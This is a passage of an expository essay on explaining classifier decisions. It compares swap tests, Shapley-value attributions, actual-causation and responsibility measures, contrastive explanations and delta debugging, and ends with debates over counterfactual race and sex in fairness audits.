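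They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (on subjects such as credit approval, wine and the age of abalone) and three of them images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks, took 20 test examples, and asked two questions about individual features: does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does, and is the output unusually sensitive to the feature? To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example, changed the feature in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on the copies.

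SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near x, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at x), sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The networks were mostly good, with average accuracies between 80% and 100% on the seven classification datasets, so poor models are unlikely to explain these results.

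Finding the true answer to the first question took 20 runs per feature. The SHAP scores on the tables were averaged over 100 reference examples and 500 sets of features, yet failed to predict that answer. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that one should state exactly what one wants to know about the model and then query it directly. They admit that this can take a lot of computation, because the number of runs their method needs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together.

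Retraining is one problem for attribution scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and complete (ranking every pair). One trained copy may rely mainly on income and the next mainly on savings. Averaging over many copies gives a stable ranking, but with ties among the overlapping features. Swap results can also change with the seed, but that isn't an objection to the swap test if the claim is about one particular model, such as the one that rejected Alice.

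### What the scores still offer

Shapley values do predict swap results when the model is additive, which means its output is a sum of functions of one feature each. Changing a feature in such a model has the same effect whatever the other features are. The feature therefore contributes the same amount in every order, and its Shapley value, which averages these contributions, equals the swap difference. The loan rule isn't additive, because property doesn't affect the decision for men or for unemployed applicants.

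Kumar and colleagues criticize attribution scores but grant that they may help someone begin an investigation. That seems a sensible use when a model has hundreds of features and nobody has yet made a claim to test. They also cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

More recent work suggests that other kinds of explanation share the trouble with attribution scores. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, so that the models that fit both the output and the explanation form a less complex set than the models that fit the output alone. A set's complexity here is its ability to fit random labels. SHAP values are informative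 if we know the model is a decision tree of limited depth, but not if the tree could have any depth. Counterfactual explanations are also uninformative if all we know about the model is that it is a smooth function.

The same complaint applies to a swap test. When we find that Alice would get the loan if she owned property, we learn about only one other file, and a sufficiently complicated model could do anything with the next one. But the clerk's claim was about that one file, so the test settles it even if it reveals little else.

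In the most constructive defense of the scores, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism and propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state what a reader may conclude from it. They imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The SHAP values for age rise with age when plotted for a patient and the 50 most similar patients, so the doctor would naturally think that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of their cases, it would predict a lower risk. Changing the patient's age also changes the scores of the other features, which the plot for age doesn't show.

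Their card therefore adds two lines to the plot. For every patient in the group, they vary the age, keep everything else fixed, and record how far the model's prediction moves. The lines mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor should use the SHAP plot as a guide to what a different age would do only if the lines are close together. So the scores can't replace the test here, because someone has to change the feature and run the model before the doctor can safely read them as counterfactuals.

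Günther and colleagues ask the same of counterfactual explanations. In their example, a model trained on German credit data would grant an applicant a loan if the applicant had savings of 100 marks. According to the card, this also holds for any larger amount and any type of housing, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job could alter the decision.

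## When several features fix the output together

Bob still gets the loan if we change any one of his features to Alice's value, because he is still male or still owns property. But if we change both his sex and his property ownership, we get an employed woman who rents, and the model rejects her. So Bob's sex and property ownership do affect his result, although changing one feature at a time doesn't show this.

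Halpern and Pearl (2001) describe the same structure in *Causes and Explanations*, using two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn the forest down, then under the but-for test neither arsonist caused the fire, because the other's match would have burned the forest anyway. If the fire needs both matches, then under the same test both arsonists caused it. Bob's acceptance is like the fire that needs only one match, while Alice's rejection is like the fire that needs two, since either change alone would have got her the loan.

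### Redundancy and interaction

Bob's sex and property are redundant because, given his job, each is enough for the loan without the other. Features can also combine in the opposite way, so that changing either one alone changes the output but changing both does not. Suppose a bank's fraud filter flags a payment if the card and the delivery address come from different countries, and the only countries are France and Germany. The filter flags a payment with a French card and a German address. The payment would go through if either the card were German or the address were French. With both changes, the countries differ again, so the filter flags it.

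The output depends on whether exactly one of the card and the address is French, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or". Swapping either feature alone flips the output, but swapping both leaves it unchanged.

| Base input and features | Swap one | Swap the other | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: sex, ownership | no flip | no flip | flip |
| Alice: sex, ownership | flip | flip | flip |
| Flagged payment: card, address | flip | flip | no flip |

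Single swaps give the same results for Alice and for the flagged payment, so we need the double swap to tell the two cases apart. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the results, because Alice could safely make both changes while the customer must make only one.

A tester might never look at a pair of payments like this, because both get the same output and there seems to be nothing to explain. Shapley values would not reveal the interaction either. When the two features are changed one at a time from one payment's values to the other's, each contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other. Both therefore get a Shapley value of zero, even though changing either one alone would flip the output.

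### Allowing a contingency

Halpern and Pearl repair the but-for test by letting the tester change something else first. To test whether the first arsonist caused the fire, we suppose that the second never dropped a match. The forest still burns, but now only because of the first arsonist. For Bob, we first take away his property. The model still accepts him, but if we then change his sex, it rejects him. His sex is therefore a cause of his acceptance, under the contingency that he has no property. Likewise, his property is a cause, under the contingency that his sex is changed.

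Bertossi and colleagues adapt this definition to classifiers. Let Γ be a set of features that doesn't include i, and let w be new values for them. The value xᵢ is an actual cause of the output f(x) if, for some Γ, w and v,

f(x[Γ := w]) = f(x) and f(x[Γ := w, i := v]) ≠ f(x)

The equation on the left means that the contingency alone doesn't change the output. Without this condition, we could call almost any feature a cause. For example, changing Bob's sex and property together is enough to make the model reject him. If we changed his address as well, we could then call the address a cause, with the other two changes as the contingency, even though the new address adds nothing. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar example with a circuit of two gates. Breaking the second gate is enough to change the circuit's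 output, while breaking the first makes no difference whether or not the second works, so the first gate is not a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's full definition also covers systems with intermediate steps, and including those steps can change what counts as a cause. In an example they take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we describe only the throws and the bottle, the two throws play the same role, so both count as causes. If we also describe whose rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

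The bank's code might check an applicant's sex first and look up property only for women. In that case, Bob's property played no part in his acceptance, although it would have got him the loan if he had been a woman. Code that checks property first would accept and reject the same applicants, so a test that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two programs. It therefore gives us no basis for treating Bob's sex and his property differently.

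A more awkward problem with contingencies is that a sufficiently strange one can turn almost anything into a cause. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a machine severs Fred's finger, surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works perfectly. Nobody would say that the accident caused Fred to have a working finger. Now suppose we add a loan shark who might have been waiting outside the factory to cut off the finger and throw it away. If he had been there, the accident would have saved the finger by sending Fred to the hospital. Adding this possibility makes the accident count as a cause, even though the loan shark was never there.

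Halpern and Pearl reply that we should include the loan shark only if he is a reasonable possibility, and suggest ranking contingencies by how surprising they would be. This is sensible, but someone has to judge what is reasonable. Bob without his property is an ordinary applicant, but in an image with thousands of pixels, the output might depend on almost any one pixel after some bizarre change to the others.

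### Degrees of responsibility

An actual cause can need a small contingency or a large one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. If k is the size of the smallest contingency that works, the cause has a degree of responsibility of

1 / (1 + k)

Anything that isn't a cause has responsibility 0. The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so each has responsibility 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so each has responsibility 1/6.

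For Bob, sex and ownership each need a contingency of one feature, so each has responsibility 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Losing his job would be enough for him to lose the loan, so employment has responsibility 1, while his address has 0. Alice's sex and her lack of property each have responsibility 1, while her job and address have 0. These values differ between the two applicants, unlike the single-reference Shapley values.

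Contingencies also help when features that can't change the output individually can change it together. Bertossi and Reyes (2021), in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, use a small model that takes the weather as input and outputs whether to play tennis. On a rainy, hot day with normal humidity and weak wind, the model outputs "yes", with odds of about 4.6 to 1. Raising the humidity to high multiplies the odds of "no" by eight, which flips the output, so humidity has responsibility 1. Changing the wind to strong multiplies those odds by only three, and changing the outlook from rainy to sunny by a little over two. Neither change is enough alone, but together they flip the output, so wind and outlook each have responsibility 1/2. Temperature has responsibility 0 because any other temperature would make "yes"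 more likely.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people assign responsibility. However, *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that it depends only on the smallest set of changes that a factor belongs to, not on how many such sets there are. Suppose another bank lends to anyone who owns property, and also to anyone who has both savings and a guarantor. A customer with all three would lose the loan by losing either the property and the savings or the property and the guarantor. Property belongs to both pairs and the other two features to one each, yet all three have responsibility 1/2.

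The measure also counts changes without accounting for how likely or how large they are. A feature therefore gets more responsibility when its contingency requires one absurd change than when it requires two ordinary ones.

### The RESP score on credit data

Bertossi and colleagues' RESP score combines responsibility with a population. It starts with the COUNTER score, the average effect of giving a feature a random person's value. If that is zero, it allows a contingency of one feature, then two, and so on until the effect is no longer zero:

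RESP(x, i) = max over w of (f(x′) − E[f(x′[i := V])]) / (1 + |Γ|)

Here |Γ| is the number of features in the contingency, and x′ is x after those features are changed. This change must leave the output the same. V is again the value of feature i in a random person who matches x′ in every other feature.

We can compute Bob's scores by counting acceptance as 1. Suppose again that the features are independent, half the population is male, and a tenth own property. Suppose also that nine in ten have jobs. If we take away Bob's property and then pick his sex at random, he loses the loan half the time, so sex scores 0.5/2 = 0.25. If we change his sex and then pick his ownership status at random, he loses the loan nine times in ten, so ownership scores 0.9/2 = 0.45. Employment needs no contingency, but if we pick his employment status at random, he loses the loan only one time in ten, so employment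 scores 0.1.

RESP therefore ranks employment below sex and property ownership, although employment is the only feature that could lose Bob the loan if changed alone. Like COUNTER, RESP depends on how common each value is, and few people in this population are unemployed. But it does give some credit to Bob's sex and property ownership.

Bertossi and colleagues tested RESP on the credit dataset with 23 features, explaining the results of all 1,020 people in the test data whom their model classified as high risk. They allowed contingencies of at most one feature. For 101 of these people, about a tenth, no feature received a score, which means that no change to one or two features, using values from the data, would have altered the result.

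They compared RESP with SHAP and with a "white-box" explanation, which uses the model's internal weights. The model sorts the features into ten groups, calculates a risk for each group, and combines the ten risks. The white-box explanation picks the two groups that add most to a person's overall risk and takes up to two features from each.

Bertossi and colleagues' figures show only modest agreement between RESP and the white-box explanation, although they write that RESP came "very close" to it. They compared each method's top four features for each person using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The average coefficient with the white-box explanation was 0.276 for RESP and 0.213 for SHAP. Two lists of four have a coefficient of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two. SHAP did slightly better on a cruder measure,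 sharing at least one feature with the white-box list for 88.5% of people, compared with 86.8% for RESP.

The methods differed most on the number of months since the last credit inquiry. RESP and the white-box explanation both ranked this feature first more often than any other, but SHAP never ranked it first. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this to the population used to compute SHAP. They computed RESP as if all features were independent. They had proved that exact SHAP values are intractable under that assumption, so they computed SHAP from the actual records, where hardly anyone matches a given person on many features. Because both the scores and the populations differed, we can't tell how much of the difference in rankings comes from the scores.

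It's also unclear that agreement with the white-box explanation is desirable, since that explanation measures how much a person's current values add to the risk, not how other values would change it.

RESP took much longer to compute when features had many values, mostly because of the contingencies. In a second experiment, on credit card fraud, Bertossi and colleagues sorted the values of 30 features into ranges and explained 846 transactions that a model had labeled as fraud. This took less than four minutes with ten ranges per feature and around 11 hours with 500, although the top-ranked features hardly changed.

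### Sets that guarantee an output and sets that can change it

We can list the sets of features that matter instead of scoring each feature. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the output when only their values change. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that the set would no longer work if we removed any of its features. One input can have minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set doesn't always have the fewest features possible.

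| | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | reject | {sex, ownership} | {sex}; {ownership} |
| Bob | accept | {employment, sex}; {employment, ownership} | {employment}; {sex, ownership} |

Alice's sex and lack of property together guarantee that the model rejects her, whether or not she has a job. Changing either can get her accepted. Bob's job guarantees his acceptance when combined with either his sex or his property ownership. He can lose the loan if he loses his job, or if his sex and property ownership both change.

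Each column determines the other. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one feature with every set in a collection. Bob's abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of his contrastive explanations. To hit both {employment} and {sex, ownership}, we need employment and either sex or ownership. His contrastive explanations are likewise the minimal hitting sets of his abductive ones. We can hit both {employment, sex} and {employment, ownership} with employment alone, or with sex and ownership together.

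Ignatiev and colleagues use this relationship, which Ignatiev and others established in 2020 for classifiers in general. To see why it holds, suppose a set of features A guarantees the output and a set C can change it. If A and C had no feature in common, we could change the output by changing the features in C while keeping those in A fixed, contradicting the assumption that A guarantees it. So every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Conversely, suppose we fix a set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation. The remaining features can't include a whole contrastive explanation, so changing them can't change the output, and the fixed features guarantee it.

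Someone who has found all the ways to change an output therefore doesn't need to search separately for all the ways to guarantee it. The responsibility scores in the loan example also follow from these lists, because a feature's degree of responsibility for Alice's or Bob's output is one divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains the feature.

Contrastive explanations show only that some new values would change the output. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, but when a feature has several, others may leave the output unchanged. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a rule that chooses where to take a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks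 the cinema.

On a freezing day, the rule picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Changing the temperature alters this decision only if the new temperature is hot, since the rule would still pick the cinema on a mild day. Changing the activity to skiing also alters the decision, but changing it to climbing does not. Changing both features may not alter it either, because a skier on a mild day goes to the cinema too. So temperature and activity are each contrastive explanations, but no set of features exists for which every change of values would alter the decision. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee finding such a set for every input and every classifier.

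### A guarantee over a region

Ignatiev and colleagues deal with this by specifying the new values and stating what has to stay fixed. Their "conjunctive counterfactual explanation" has three parts:

- the changed features, which form a contrastive explanation;
- a witness, which is an input that differs from x only in the changed features and gets a different output;
- the support, which is a set of other features that must keep their values from x.

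If an input has the witness's values for the changed features and x's values for the support, the explanation guarantees that its output differs from x's, whatever values the remaining features take.

For Alice, we can choose sex as the changed feature. The witness is an employed man who rents in the center, and the support is employment. The explanation is that she would be accepted if she were male and still employed, whatever her other features. This covers four of the sixteen possible applicants, since ownership and address can each take either value. The swap test would have covered only one of them, the witness.

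An even stronger statement holds for Bob's job. If he lost it, the model would reject him whatever his sex, property or address, so the support is empty. The support is also empty for his sex and property together, because the model rejects every woman who rents.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the changed features are the same as those of an ordinary contrastive explanation. The guarantee is new, and their algorithm finds it in two rounds. For Alice, the algorithm starts with all four features marked as changed and Bob as the witness.

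1. Restore Alice's sex. Can the model still accept someone who is not male? It can, for example an employed woman who owns property. Sex is no longer marked as changed, and this woman becomes the witness.
2. Restore Alice's employment as well, and the model can still accept the applicant. But if we also restore her lack of property, it can't, so ownership stays marked. Restoring her address does no harm. The changed feature is therefore ownership, and the witness is an employed woman who owns property in the center.
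3. Now ask which of the witness's other features we can free without losing the guarantee. Sex and address can vary, but employment can't, so employment is the support.

If we had started with ownership instead of sex, the changed feature would have been sex. The second round doesn't need to test the changed features, because each must be necessary. If the output were guaranteed without one of them, a smaller change would have been enough in the first round.

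With n features, the algorithm makes fewer than 2n checks. Each check covers all inputs of a certain kind, so running the model once generally isn't enough. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into logical or numerical constraints and give these to a solver. This requires knowing the model's internals, so someone who can only submit files to the bank can't use the method.

They tested it on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. For each dataset, they trained a collection of decision trees and a small neural network. Their algorithm always finished, in an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The median number of changed features was one for both kinds of model, so at least half of the predictions would have flipped after a suitable change to a single feature. For one network prediction, the explanation changed 25 features.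 For the trees only, they also tried to list all the nearest inputs with a different output, which took more than five minutes in 428 cases.

The guarantees were much broader for the tree models, where 58% of features were free on average, than for the networks, where only 17% were. For 22% of the network predictions, no feature was free, so the region contained only the witness and the guarantee showed nothing beyond what running the model once on the witness would show. Choosing a witness further from the boundary between classes reduced this share to 12%. The largest of these networks had only 1,121 adjustable parameters.

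Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their explanations with those from three searches that return a single input, including the method of Wachter and colleagues. In 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the search and the model, their explanations changed no more features than the search did. They warn against using this result to rank the methods, since Wachter's method tries to keep the total size of the changes small rather than the number of changes.

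One can also take an input found by such a search and identify a set of its features that guarantees its output. For DiCE, another of the three searches, this set left out at least one of the features it had suggested changing in 23% of cases with the tree models, so the person would have been told to change something that the new output didn't depend on.

### The cost of searching sets of swaps

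A tester who can only run the model has to search through combinations of swaps. If x and r differ in k features, there are 2ᵏ mixtures of the two. For 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to try before any larger sets. In the worst case, only one mixture flips the output, and the tester can't tell from the others which one it is.

Knowing how the model works doesn't remove the difficulty. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete when every variable has two values, which means no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder when variables have more values. Finding the size of the smallest contingency adds fairly little difficulty. Each step asks whether a contingency of at most a given size exists, and the answer halves the range of possible sizes, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm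 of the number of variables.

The search becomes much easier if we settle for a set from which no single swap can be dropped. Programmers have done this since the late 1990s with a method called delta debugging. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, list the differences between a case where a program works and one where it fails, then look for a small set of differences that still produces the failure. In our terms, the working case is the base input, the failing case is the reference input, and each difference is a swap.

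The method splits the differences into two groups and tries each alone. If one produces the failure, it discards the other and keeps searching within that group. If neither does, it splits the differences into smaller groups, then tries each group alone and also all the differences outside that group. It stops when removing any single remaining difference makes the failure go away.

Suppose Bob's acceptance is the working case and Alice's rejection is the failure, and they differ in sex, ownership and address. The method might first give Bob Alice's sex, then her ownership and address together, and the model accepts him both times. It then tries the features one by one and in pairs. Changing sex and ownership together produces a rejection, so the method discards address. Neither remaining change is enough alone, so the search ends. In an example this small, the method runs all eight mixtures,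 but with thousands of differences it can skip a great many by discarding whole groups at once.

With n differences, delta debugging needs about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst. For 8,721 differences, that ranges from 13 tests to 76 million. The method needs considerably fewer tests if the problem is monotone, meaning that when a set of differences doesn't produce the failure, no part of it does either. The change from Bob to Alice is monotone, but the fraud filter isn't, because changing both the card and the address has no effect while changing either one does. When a problem isn't monotone, the final set may also be larger than necessary, since removing two differences together might preserve the failure even though removing either one does not. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) is part of ongoing work to make the method faster.

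Cleve and Zeller's 8,721 differences came from a real case in which a new version of the debugger GDB failed where the old one had worked. Their method found the one change responsible after 470 tests. Most of those tests gave no usable result, because an arbitrary mixture of old and new code rarely makes a working program. When they grouped changes that belonged to the same function, they needed 97 tests. In another case, printing a web page crashed the browser Mozilla, and the method cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests.

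One can do the same with a program that is already running. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, describes how delta debugging compares the state of a working run, meaning the values of all its variables at some moment, with the state of a failing run. It transfers some of the differences from one run to the other and checks whether the failure follows. Repeating this at several moments gives a chain of causes from the input to the crash. A state can be very large, and the one that Zeller shows, from a compiler, has 42,991 variables. (Researchers do something similar with the internal values of neural networks, where components can be redundant in the same way as Bob's sex and property.)

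Zeller also insists that a cause need not be an error. An experiment can prove that a difference causes a failure, but to call it an error, we need to know what the program should have done. Bob's job and his sex both helped him get the loan, but we can't learn from swapping features, singly or in sets, that a bank is allowed to consider his job and not his sex.

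## When a feature cannot change alone

Suppose the bank's form also asks whether the applicant is pregnant, and Bob answers no. If the clerk replaces his answer with a pregnant applicant's, the file now describes a pregnant man. The model will still return an output, but the bank will almost never receive an application like this.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention similar cases, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Sometimes the contradiction is arithmetical. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the other two. A bank might record an applicant's debt, her income and the ratio of the two. If we raise only her income, the recorded ratio will be wrong.

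Liu and Lorini describe classifiers in a logic that can leave out impossible inputs, such as pregnant men, and leaving them out affects what counts as true of the classifier. Simply running the model does not exclude such inputs. If a person wrote the rule, we can at least read what it does with pregnant men. If the model learned its rule from data, there were no pregnant men to learn from, so its output for them depends on how the learning method happens to extrapolate to cases far from its training data.

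### How extrapolation distorts results

Much of the evidence comes from permutation importance, which is like running the swap test on a whole dataset with random reference inputs. The method shuffles one feature's values among the people in the data, leaves the other features unchanged, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

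Hooker and Mentch tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests (which average many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 examples. For both, shuffling ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When they made all the features independent, the ranking was correct.

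A smaller simulation, in which the outcome depended only on the first of two correlated features, shows where the error comes from. Many training examples had both features high or both low, and for such inputs the forest's output barely depended on the second feature. Hardly any examples had one feature high and the other low. A tree predicts the outcome for such an input by averaging over the training examples in the same group, and the second feature may have been used to form that group. The forest's output for these inputs therefore depends on a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained on data of this kind diverged more and more as the inputs moved away from the training data.

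The shuffling result is accurate, because the forest's output does change with the second feature in that region, but it doesn't show that the feature matters for ordinary cases. Similarly, if changing Bob's file to say he is pregnant flips the output, then the output depends on pregnancy when the other features have Bob's values. This may be irrelevant to how the model treats any applicant who could exist.

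Borgonovo and colleagues found much larger distortions in real data on house prices around Boston. One of their models was a linear regression that also used products of pairs of features. They scored each feature by how much shuffling it increased the model's squared error. With free shuffling, the share of land zoned for large lots scored highest, at about 220, and the crime rate scored about 95. The variance of the prices was only about 84, so shuffling either feature made the model worse than guessing the average price every time. They then predicted each feature from the others and shuffled only what the prediction left unexplained, after a transformation that kept the new values within the observed range. The two scores fell to 0.72 and 0.65.

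SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For a house with a predicted value of 6, it gave the property tax rate a score of 448, and one of the hybrid inputs used to compute that score had a predicted value of −1000.

The random forest that Borgonovo and colleagues trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its output stays within the range of those outcomes, whereas products of features can become enormous for unusual combinations. In a linear model without products, a swap has the same effect whatever the other features' values, and Hooker and Mentch found that shuffling ranked the features of such models correctly even when the features were correlated. How much a tester should worry about a strange input therefore depends partly on the kind of model.

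Methods that remove features have a similar problem, since most models need some value in every position. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) catalogs the substitutes, including a fixed default value, a random draw from the whole range, and a draw that takes the remaining features into account. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of a fixed value on an image classifier in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained the same kind of network from scratch on the altered photographs, it reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels was enough to classify most of the pictures, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered images looked unlike the ones the first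 classifier was trained on.

Retraining controls for this, but it produces a new model, which may rely on pixels that the old one ignored. That may be acceptable for Hooker and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare methods for ranking pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several later studies found possible pitfalls in the fixed replacement value, even with retraining. Retraining doesn't help the clerk, because the claim is about the particular model that rejected Alice.

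### Three policies for the other features

If changing one feature can create an impossible input, we have to decide what to do with the other features. To see why this matters, consider a variant of the bank's model that accepts employed applicants who are either men or homeowners living in the center. All housing in the town's center is for rent, so owners always live outside it. The variant rejects Alice too, because she is a woman who rents. If we change Alice from a renter to an owner, should we also change her address?

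| Policy | File or files to test | Variant's output |
|---|---|---|
| Hold all other features fixed | Alice as an owner in the center | accept |
| Let dependent features follow | Alice as an owner outside the center | reject |
| Draw the other features from data on owners | real owners, all living outside the center | accept the employed men, reject the rest |

Ownership gets Alice her loan under the first policy but not under the second. The third policy gives a proportion. Suppose everyone in town has a job, and men make up 75% of owners and 50% of renters. The variant then accepts 75% of owners and 50% of renters. Ownership seems to help, but no owner in town got a loan because of it. The men would have been accepted anyway, and the women's addresses disqualify them.

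A tester could narrow the draw by keeping Alice's sex and job and drawing only an address from employed women who own property. These women all live outside the center, so the variant would reject Alice, as it does when address follows ownership. But the tester then has to choose which of Alice's features to keep, and the data don't determine that choice.

### Which question each policy answers

Holding everything else fixed shows what the model uses. Another model that accepts all employed men and no one else would agree with the variant about every person in town, and only a file for a female owner in the center can distinguish the two. An auditor should care about the difference because a developer may start selling apartments in the center next year. Holding everything else fixed also requires no knowledge of the town, so two testers who disagree about how ownership affects address will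 still get the same result.

The argument against it is that the result may be an accident of training. If the bank trained the variant on local files, none of them showed an owner in the center, so training it again might produce the opposite output. The result could also mislead Alice. If the clerk tells her that she would have got the loan as an owner, she may buy a house outside the center, move there, apply again and be rejected again.

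Changing the dependent features too shows what would have happened to Alice, which is more likely to be what she wants to know. To do this, the tester has to know which features depend on which others. In this town, buying a home would force Alice to move, but moving out of the center wouldn't make her an owner. Records of who lives where show only that ownership and address go together, so the tester must use another source to determine the direction of dependence, and people may disagree about it.

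The second policy can also hide a feature's effect. Changing ownership alone gets Alice accepted, but changing her address as well gets her rejected again. Someone who compared only the first and last files might conclude that the variant doesn't use ownership.

Drawing from data shows what output to expect for people with a given feature value. Every file in the full draw belongs to a real person, which avoids extrapolation, and the tester needs no theory of the housing market. The method is good for noticing that ownership goes with acceptance, but it doesn't help much in finding out why, because it mixes the effect of ownership with every other difference between owners and renters.

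Kumar and colleagues note that computing an exact Shapley value by drawing the replaced features from their distribution given the others requires a separate probability distribution for every subset of the n features, of which there are 2ⁿ. They also show that adding an exact copy of one feature to the data can change the other features' scores even if the model's outputs stay the same, so two audits of effectively the same model could produce different scores. Since holding the other features fixed leads to unrealistic inputs, they call the choice between the two methods a "catch-22".

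That seems too pessimistic for the swap test. Their complaint is about scores meant to serve every purpose, but a tester usually has a particular claim to check. The first policy tests "the model used her ownership status", and the second tests "she would have got the loan if she had bought a home". If both claims matter, applying the second policy as well takes one more run. The only real exception is an entry computed from the swapped one, such as the ratio of debt to income, which should change too unless the question is which columns of the form the model reads.

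### Audits that swap sex or race

The policies can disagree in audits for discrimination too. An auditor who changes only the entry for sex measures its direct effect on the output. If the auditor also changes the features that sex influences, such as occupation or income, the result is the total effect, which includes any effect through these proxies. In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) propose a method that measures both, by changing a feature alone and by changing it together with the features that lie between it and the output. They warn that changing the feature alone generally doesn't describe a valid counterfactual person, because someone of the other sex would probably have differed in those other features as well.

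A direct effect of zero is weak evidence of fairness. A bank can guarantee it by deleting sex from the form, but the model may still penalize part-time work, which more women than men do. The total effect would include this penalty, but also any gap in pay that arose long before the application, for which the bank may say it isn't responsible. Phenomenal World (2019) describes a compromise in which the auditor follows the effect of race along each path to the output and permits only effects along paths "deemed" fair, though someone still has to decide which paths those are.

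The outcome of *Bostock*, in which the Supreme Court used the but-for test, depended on a choice of this kind. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, recall that the dissenters preferred to compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would have fired too. The majority held constant the sex of the people the employee is attracted to, while the dissenters held constant his sexual orientation. Changing the employee's sex must change one of these, because together they determine his sex. Both sides agreed about what the employer would have done in each case, so more testing couldn't have settled the dispute.

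### The objection that race is not a separate feature

Some critics reject the idea of changing a person's race and nothing else. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this idea treats race like freckles, as a mark one could remove from a person without affecting anything else. She defends the view, common among social scientists, that practices such as slavery and segregation created racial categories, and that race consists of the resulting social relations and meanings.

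If that is right, two résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race aren't otherwise identical. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a high school diploma. Segregation left many cities with large differences in quality between schools in Black and white neighborhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's apparent race. One could try to correct for this by naming the school or adding a test score, but those carry racial associations too. Similarly, an interviewer may read the same skirt differently on a man than on a woman.

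In a well-known reply, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose studying perceived race instead, because one can change what a decision-maker believes about an applicant's race at the moment of a decision, but not the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers on causal inference. Kohler-Hausmann had already objected that perceived race has the same problem, because it affects what the applicant's qualifications mean to the decision-maker.

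Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to algorithms. Their example is Nora, who earns $40,000 and is refused a mortgage. The meaning of "if Nora had earned $60,000" is fairly clear, but "if Nora had not been Latina" makes sense only once someone has said what being Latina is. Skeptics about race think there is nothing to change. Those who think society constructs race can't separate it from the injustices that shaped it. Perhaps only a biological theory of race would let someone change race alone, and Kasirzadeh and Smart consider that theory scientifically outdated. They don't think "perceived race" avoids the difficulty, because people disagree about what they are perceiving. They ask anyone who uses such counterfactuals to state their assumptions, including which theory of race they use and why the two versions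 of Nora count as similar.

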